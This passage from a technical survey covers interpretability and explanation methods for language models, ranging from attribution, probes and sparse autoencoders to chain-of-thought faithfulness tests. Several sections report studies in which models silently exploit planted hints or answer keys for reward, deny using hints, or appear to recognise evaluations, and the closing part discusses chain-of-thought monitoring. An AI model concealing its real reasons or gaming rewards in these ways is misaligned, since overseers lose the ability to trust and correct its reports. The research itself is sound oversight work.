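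These comparisons overstate how much interpretability reduces performance, because the rival models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. To separate the effect of the concept module from that of computation, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the module. They found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. But each comparison kept the training objective the same, so it did not measure any loss from switching from next-token prediction to masking, which the input scores require. Masking caused at least one such loss. Too much of it late in pretraining erased about a quarter of the model's best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the developers had to repair the damage afterwards.

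Steerling's input scores have also not yet been shown to be faithful. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track all concern concepts. For input scores, the model uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word stay within what the model saw in training, although Madsen and colleagues write that the whole path does. Each position in a training input holds either a mask or a word, never a blend such as 40 percent mask and 60 percent "bad". Masking each token and measuring the change would fit their own definition better.

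Nguyen, who is also at Guide Labs and helped build Steerling, found that the summed scores missed 18 percent of the change in output for the base model at 256 steps and 13 percent for the instruction-tuned version at 2,048 steps. Those measurements apparently used an all-zero baseline instead of the mask, and the paper's deletion tests used OLMoE rather than Steerling. An independent deletion test of Steerling with real masks would be more informative than either set of results.

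The evidence for the concept scores is better but incomplete. In the instruction-tuned model, concepts account for 89 percent of the size of the contributions to a logit, but this includes the unknown concepts, which have no prior label. Known and unknown concepts also overlapped more after instruction tuning. In a blind study of 34 concepts, people rated Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50. They judged whether a name fitted a list of words typical of the concept in the training text, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the corresponding variable does inside Steerling.

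Developers cannot simply add these properties to an existing model. Fine-tuning a finished model on masked text brings masked inputs into its training distribution and takes less compute than pretraining, but Madsen and colleagues expect it to give weaker guarantees.

### Generated answers and long prompts

In a longer answer, the model's own earlier tokens are part of the input, so they receive scores too. If a model asked about Dallas writes "Texas" and then "Austin", the word "Texas" may well get most of the credit for "Austin". That score is correct for the last step, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which part of the question led to the answer.

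Nguyen used 120 short factual questions to measure how much attributions depend on which tokens are scored and which number is explained. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total attribution and the question received 25 percent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens that carry no content. When the calculation held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit changed the rankings about as much. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which number it explains and which tokens could receive a score.

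Holding the generated tokens fixed leaves out the influence that "Dallas" had on "Austin" through "Texas". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead builds a graph of influences among prompt tokens and generated tokens, then adds up the influence along all paths from the prompt to the answer. This suits models that write long reasoning before they answer, but errors in individual links can accumulate along a path.

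With long prompts, the usual aim is to find which of many documents or passages led to an answer. *TracLLM* (2025) combines a search through the passages with leave-one-out scores. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, which gave models six passages per cybersecurity question, it was usually the best of the four methods at finding useful passages. On Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone recovered all of the model's accuracy gain from the full text. Removing those three reduced the gain by only 44 percent, because the remaining passages could partly replace them.

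A passage can also score low because the model already knows its content. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the source of half the passages and scored the passages again. The three methods that rely on output probabilities gave lower scores than before, and agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues count the new scores as unfaithful because the passages still support the answer. That is debatable, since a low score correctly describes the effect of removing a passage the model no longer needs. But the finding matters to anyone who uses the scores to check sources, because a passage can be excellent evidence for an answer and still score near zero.

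The scores also did not show which passages the model already knew. With rules that Trinh and colleagues devised for this purpose, the best method classified 52 percent of the passages correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking the model the question without any passages shows whether it can answer from memory, but not which passages it has learned.

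## Explaining an output from the model's internal activity

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out what happens between the prompt and the answer, because scores for parts of the input don't show this. They can read an activation, which means working out what it represents, or change it and see whether the output changes. A small made-up model shows why reading alone isn't enough.

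The model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, and it has three internal numbers. The number c represents the city and is 1 for Dallas and −1 for Oakland. From c the model computes s, which represents the state and is 1 for Texas and −1 for California. It also computes r, a copy of c that no later step uses. The model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento", measured as the difference between their logits, is

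d = 3s + c

This gives 4 for Dallas and −4 for Oakland.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen property in a model's activations. They run the model on labelled examples, such as texts that do and don't concern Texas, and record the activations h at one layer. Then they fit weights w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it isn't.

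In the miniature model, a probe trained on r would detect Texas perfectly, even though r has no effect on the answer. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it.

Accurate detection is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to flag harmful requests, for example, may not care whether the model relies on the same signal as the probe. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples, and found that linear probes were very effective and needed little compute. But a probe can only find a property that someone has thought of and labelled examples for.

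### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one activation from the second run into the first, let the rest of the model continue, and measure the change in the output. In the miniature model, copying from the Oakland run into the Dallas run has these effects:

| Number copied | Preference for "Austin" | Share of the full change |
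|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0% |
| r | 4 | 0% |
| s | −3 + 1 = −2 | 75% |
| c | −3 − 1 = −4 | 100% |

The full change is 8, from 4 to −4, and copying s produces 6 of it. Copying r produces none, which shows that the probe was wrong. Copying c produces all of it because the model then recomputes s from c. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because most of c's effect passes through s.

The result depends on the second prompt. If that prompt had been about Houston, copying s would not have changed the answer, because Houston is also in Texas. A patching experiment therefore explains why the model gave one answer rather than a particular alternative, which researchers have to choose. Backup components can also hide an effect, as they do when researchers remove parts of a model.

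Patching every layer at every token position takes a lot of computation. A model with 100 layers and a 1,000-token prompt has 100,000 such combinations, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from gradients, but gradients describe small changes better than large ones.

Real activations also contain thousands of numbers, and superposition mixes many features in them. Copying a whole activation from the Oakland prompt might transfer California along with everything else the model represents at that position. To replace Texas with California and change nothing else, researchers need to know which directions represent the two states.

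### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labelled examples. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of mostly zero strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Researchers call the entries of z latents. Each has a direction, which is a column of W_dec, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents:

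L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The number λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions over accurate ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activations. In many of their comparisons, about 160 latents were active at a time.

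The penalty makes latents understate the strength of features. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with strength a, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. If the latent has value z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9 instead of 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a different encoder because of such biases in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Other designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and limit how many latents can be active.

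The size of the dictionary also affects which latents it learns. Suppose a model represents "Texas" and "city" by two directions at right angles, and a text about Dallas activates both at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each can rebuild the activation exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary has room for a third latent, "Texan city", that points halfway between them. On its own, this latent can rebuild the activation at strength √2, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours it, and the "Texas" latent stops activating on texts about Dallas.

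Researchers call the division of a latent into narrower ones "feature splitting", and they call the resulting gaps in the broader latent "feature absorption". Anyone who checked only the "Texas" latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented Texas when processing text about Dallas. Limiting the number of active latents also encourages absorption, because one latent replaces two. The explanation therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

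The latents start without labels. Usually, one language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label, and another uses the label to predict which new texts will activate it. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. A label can score well without naming what the latent represents. If a corpus mentions cattle ranching mostly in connection with Texas, both "Texas" and "cattle ranching" could be good predictors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts that the OpenAI researchers who first automated the procedure acknowledged this problem. A label that names the wrong concept may fail on different data.

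Even a good dictionary doesn't capture all of a model's internal activity. Explained variance measures how much it captures, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always using the average activation. One of the fully trained autoencoders in the Korznikov experiments reached 0.85. The remaining 15 percent of the variance has no latents or labels, and that percentage doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the output.

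### How sparse autoencoders perform in tests

Most of the evidence on practical tasks has been disappointing. Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on the same harmful-intent task as the probes, and the autoencoders did worse. Because of this result and parallel work, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents with logistic regression on the activations. Logistic regression was better on average across their datasets in every setting they tried. In an informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe finding several apparent advantages for sparse autoencoders that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. This is a good reason to distrust positive results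 reported without such a comparison.

*AxBench* (2025) tests steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. For example, a steered model might have to bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at this task. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute that result. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling the autoencoders' latents, they came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters. This suggests that the autoencoders had learned useful directions that the original procedure missed. But using supervision gives up some of the main attraction of sparse autoencoders, which is that they don't need it.

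Other tests are meant to measure the quality of the dictionary itself. *SAEBench* (2025) collects several of them. Some measure how well a few latents can classify text by language, profession or sentiment. Others check whether deleting latents removes one concept while leaving other concepts intact.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests. It ran each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. One test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and checks whether probes for related classes still work. When it deleted 50 latents, the average score was 0.094, but scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 to count as reliably different. When it deleted 500, scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as though training made them worse. A test of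 how well deleting latents removes a probe's bias had the same fault.

The most reliable test used 113 datasets to measure how well a few latents classify text, but even it separated variants of the same design poorly. Chanin trained four variants with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished them with any confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

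A repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing, so Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. If the tests measure what an autoencoder has learned, these versions should score much lower than fully trained ones. In the main comparisons, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of their labels, and 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text with a single latent. They scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language people speak there.

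However, the version that did best on reconstruction and editing is only partly random. Each of its directions starts at random and can move during training as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. If u is the starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, both of unit length, then the direction 0.8u + 0.6f is allowed and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version can learn a lot within the limit.

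Versions with completely fixed directions did clearly worse. They explained 58 percent of the variance, against 85 percent with full training, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, against 0.72 to 0.74. The reconstruction and editing tests therefore do detect some learning. The classification test is less informative, because among tens of thousands of latents a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

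Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that most of these tests look for concepts that researchers already know and have labelled, which is what probes are for. This is a reasonable distinction, because a dictionary that is worse than a probe at detecting harmful requests could still reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

The evidence on discovery isn't encouraging either. Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, tasks where a dictionary might be expected to reveal something unexpected, but simple methods did about as well. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to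 9 percent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The dictionaries mostly found the most common features, while someone looking for an unexpected fault in a model may well need the rare ones. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of one another, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

### Attribution graphs

Even an accurate dictionary describes only one place in the model at a time. An attribution graph is meant to connect such descriptions into a path from prompt to answer. Lindsey and colleagues used one to find the intermediate step "Texas" between "Dallas" in the prompt and "Austin" in the answer.

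The original model is too complex to trace directly, so researchers built a replacement using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and it imitates the original model's neurons. Its latents take the activations at one layer as input and are trained to predict what the neurons add at that layer and later ones.

To trace a prompt, researchers run the original model on it and record the attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. They hold this pattern fixed in the replacement model and add a correction wherever its results differ from the original's. The connections between latents are then linear, so a latent's direct contribution is its strength times the connection's weight. If the "Texas" latent has strength 2 and its connection to "Austin" has weight 1.5, it adds 3 to the "Austin" logit. They then remove weak connections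 and group latents with similar meanings. The corrections remain in the graph as unexplained contributions.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they describe in detail are successes. The estimate of a quarter is their own judgement, not a measured rate of correct explanations. It would therefore be risky for an assessor to expect a useful graph for any particular output.

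A graph is also only a hypothesis about the original model, because it traces the replacement model, which may reach the same outputs in a different way. Swapping Texas for California reduces this worry, because the researchers observed the result in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that some of the problem remains, since the directions the researchers changed still came from the transcoder. It also stresses how much human work each graph takes, which rules out using the method on every answer from a model with millions of users.

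### Reading the words a model is ready to use

A cheaper method reads activations as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, and here it records how each number in the model's final layer responds to a small change in each number at an earlier layer ℓ. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

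J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers every position t and the positions t′ from there onwards. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then by W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into logits:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the activation and "softmax" turns the logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and works less well in earlier layers.

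When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how far the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

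These swaps might have worked only because the direction for "spider" includes part of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The swaps of intermediate steps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than the answer swaps, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

The lens also provides a real example of information that is present but unused. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. The readout was accurate in all three tasks but explained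 the model's behaviour only in the two naming tasks.

A further experiment shows why explained variance can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues computed directions for many concepts and split each into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought that concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent. The 15 percent of variance that a sparse autoencoder fails to explain could likewise contain what matters most for an answer.

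Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. The evidence for this comparison is mixed. In one test, they made the same kind of swap in questions that asked different things about a country, month, animal or number. The swap produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

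Assessors will find the lens hard to read in roughly the first third of the layers. It also shows only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by scoring whole candidate phrases against an activation. It checks that the scores depend on the activation by swapping in a different activation while keeping the candidates fixed. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour can bypass the representations that the lens reads. An assessor therefore can't rule out suspicious activity just because the lens shows none.

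### Models that describe activations in sentences

A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used language models to write fuller descriptions. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor (AR) reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

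L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, where descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions earn a higher reward.

A description can score well on this loss without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial way of writing. Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

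The researchers checked several descriptions in other ways. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common choices. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

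In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A description can therefore be a useful lead even before it is confirmed.

Some descriptions contain false claims. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the text never mentions. A reader can catch this error by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's intentions in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the general theme right, and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

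*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the training loss tests whether a description gives the reconstructor enough information to identify the activation, not whether it explains the activation. A false description can pass this test if it reliably goes with the right activation.

The argument matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that something in the activations tracks the difference between evaluations and real conversations. But activations that only represented how artificial a prompt sounds would produce the same results, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model believed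 it was being tested.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests a similar concern on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The reconstructor ranked the verbalizer's description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked that description above a fluent copy with one false claim added only 60.2 percent of the time over 35 cases (standard error 6.7 points). This is about one and a half standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the result is compatible with no ability to detect the false claim.

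In this test, Denamganaï counted the verbalizer's description as true without checking it. If the description already contained a fabricated claim, both versions were partly false. He also tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, and claims about the model's intentions may be even harder to check.

A better test would use recorded facts independent of both the model and the verbalizer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) builds one for the open model Qwen3-8B from English essays by writers from nine native-language groups. Each writer's native language is known, so researchers can check whether descriptions of the model's activations reveal it when the model doesn't state it.

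### What researchers have tried on large models

Anthropic has applied several of these methods to its commercial models. It drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, used the J-lens mainly on Sonnet 4.5 with checks on other Claude models, and trained natural language autoencoders for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It also used those autoencoders to test Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so model size alone doesn't prevent the use of these methods.

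The most detailed critical tests were done on much smaller models. Chanin's experiments on real activations mainly used Gemma-2-2B, and Korznikov and colleagues used that model and Llama-3-8B. Their results show that a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a dictionary is good, but we can't tell from them how good the dictionaries for Claude or GPT-4 are.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because its parameters aren't public. They can try the methods on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens example on one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and autoencoders for popular open models. Checking a modified version of a model may not require a new autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explained variance drops little after light fine-tuning, though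 this doesn't show that the descriptions stay accurate.

Results from a replication on a small model may also not apply to a large one. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have a workspace as rich or as reliable as the one they describe. If the lens failed on an open model with a few billion parameters, the method might be flawed, or the model might lack the representations the lens was built to read.

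## Explanations the model writes itself

Anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons, even though few people can inspect a model's activations. The chatbot may write these reasons before or after its answer, and the order affects what they can explain.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. The chain becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer, but the model doesn't have to rely on it. Training typically rewards correct answers, so a chain that omits part of what produced the answer can earn the same reward as a complete one.

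A justification requested after the model answers can't have influenced the answer. The model can draw on its earlier activations while writing the justification, so it may describe them correctly. It can also write the reasons people usually give, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it claimed to have carried the 1 in an addition problem. Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by running experiments on the model.

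### Planting a hint

In the hint test, researchers give the model a known reason to change its answer. They first ask a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose the model chooses B. They ask again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now chooses C, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 300 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges it in 75 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 25 percent.

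That was the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added six kinds of hints to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and an answer key obtained without permission. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, had a rate of 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Further reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rate only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

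Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

Much of newer models' apparent progress in acknowledging hints may come from differences in the test. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

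The definition alone can change the result substantially. For the professor hint, one of Young's scoring procedures accepted any chain of thought with a matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and gave 97.3 percent. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and gave 53.9 percent. A model that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for C on other grounds passes the first and fails the second. The judging prompt also included at most 4,000 characters of reasoning (roughly 1,000 tokens), while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote a median of 3,818 tokens, so the judge could easily miss a late admission.

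Some answers also change by chance. Suppose any rewording of a question shifts 9 percent of a model's answers, spread evenly over the other three options. About 3 percent of answers would then switch to the hinted option. MiniMax-M2.5, the model that hints influenced least, switched to the hinted option in 20.2 percent of runs, so about one in seven of its switches could be accidental. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint would be correct, but Young's measure would count it as unfaithful.

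Users who see only the final answer learn less. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) follows up on this gap and finds that final answers almost never mention a hint that the chain of thought leaves out. Young describes the gap as suppression, but it may also reflect the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer and gave them little reason to discuss what influenced it. Outright denials are harder to explain this way. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints while demonstrably using them.

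The test also depends on hints that change the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted cues mislead the most capable models less and less often, which leaves few changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's statement in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness. However, the models Young tested still switched answers in 20 to 45 percent of runs.

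### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and edit the chain of thought. They cut it short, delete it, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, and then have the model answer from the altered text. If they change "12 × 4 = 48" to "12 × 4 = 58", a model that relies on the text should carry the error into its answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Like deletion tests on inputs, these edits can produce text unlike anything in the training data.

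According to Young, Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. A model can often work out a step that was deleted from the text, so another variant uses a method called unlearning to remove the step from the model's parameters.

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026), Pal, Bau and Singh gave five reasoning models problems from MedCalc-Bench, where the task is to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. In one condition, they left the space for reasoning empty. Average accuracy was 29 percent, against 32 percent with the models' own reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better without reasoning (45 percent against 43). The chain of thought added little on these problems, although the models may have written some steps in their answers instead.

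In the other condition, they replaced each model's chain of thought with one from another model, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 14 to 34 percent when it received reasoning from the much larger QwQ-32B, while GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 43 to 24 percent when it received the smallest model's reasoning. Agreement between models rose from a baseline of 25 to 66 percent, and some of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

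A chain of thought can steer a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it. Pal and colleagues take agreement between models as a sign that explanations generalise from one model to another. That is useful, but it is little evidence of faithfulness, because a text with every step except the final result will lead most competent readers to the same result, however its author arrived at it. Reinforcement learning increased this agreement without always improving the reasoning. For one small model, agreement rose from 11 to 39 percent, while the accuracy of the models that received its reasoning stayed at about 30 percent.

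Some evidence also suggests that models sometimes settle on an answer before they start writing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes to a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint, and were as accurate as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. This doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because a probe might detect only that the question is hard for the model, and a model without a firm answer is presumably more likely to use a hint.

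### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests of this. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer from the input and the explanation, which is trivial if the explanation reveals the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the input, the model's answer and the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to an altered input.

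Mayne and colleagues ran the counterfactual version on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about another patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two details. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

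score = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent.

Across seven datasets, the models scored between 11 and 37 percent. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

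To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower, which the researchers interpret as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent but small, since the replacements still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from a reasonable account of why someone might give that answer.

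These tasks were also simple, with two possible answers and a short list of attributes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) extended the test to human readers, with results that Mayne and colleagues also describe as positive. Behaviour in ordinary use is harder to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds unexpected responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompt and runs the model again. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs.

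When Karvonen and colleagues applied the system to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. Three tools that read activations, including models that describe activations in sentences, didn't improve predictions. Training a model on the outcomes of prompt edits did, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. But the researchers acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead.

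### Why the tests disagree

The hint test measures whether the text acknowledges one known influence. Editing the text shows whether the answer depends on it, and the predictability test measures whether the text conveys a pattern in the model's answers. An explanation can easily pass one test and fail another.

Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and the model then takes its answer from that argument. Replacing the argument would change the answer, so the chain of thought passes the editing test, but it fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor. Haiku's account of how it adds is unfaithful but still useful for predicting its answers. The schoolbook method gives the right total for any two numbers, so a reader who believes the account will predict correctly whenever the model adds correctly.

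Young cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who found that different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data. Sun (2026) examines highlighted input words, free-text explanations and chains of thought in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July. Sun argues that no single form of explanation or measure is sufficient for every task, and presents a framework for checking whether existing faithfulness measures for chains of thought are reliable.

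The test should therefore depend on what the assessor suspects. An assessor who suspects that an applicant's nationality affects a model's decisions should vary the nationality and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. If the question is whether a written calculation produced a drug dose, it is more informative to edit the calculation and check whether the dose changes.

### Why hard tasks may need written reasoning

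A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when AI systems reason in human language, overseers have a chance to notice an intention to misbehave. It recommends combining this monitoring with other safety methods, because monitoring will miss some cases and may stop working as models change.

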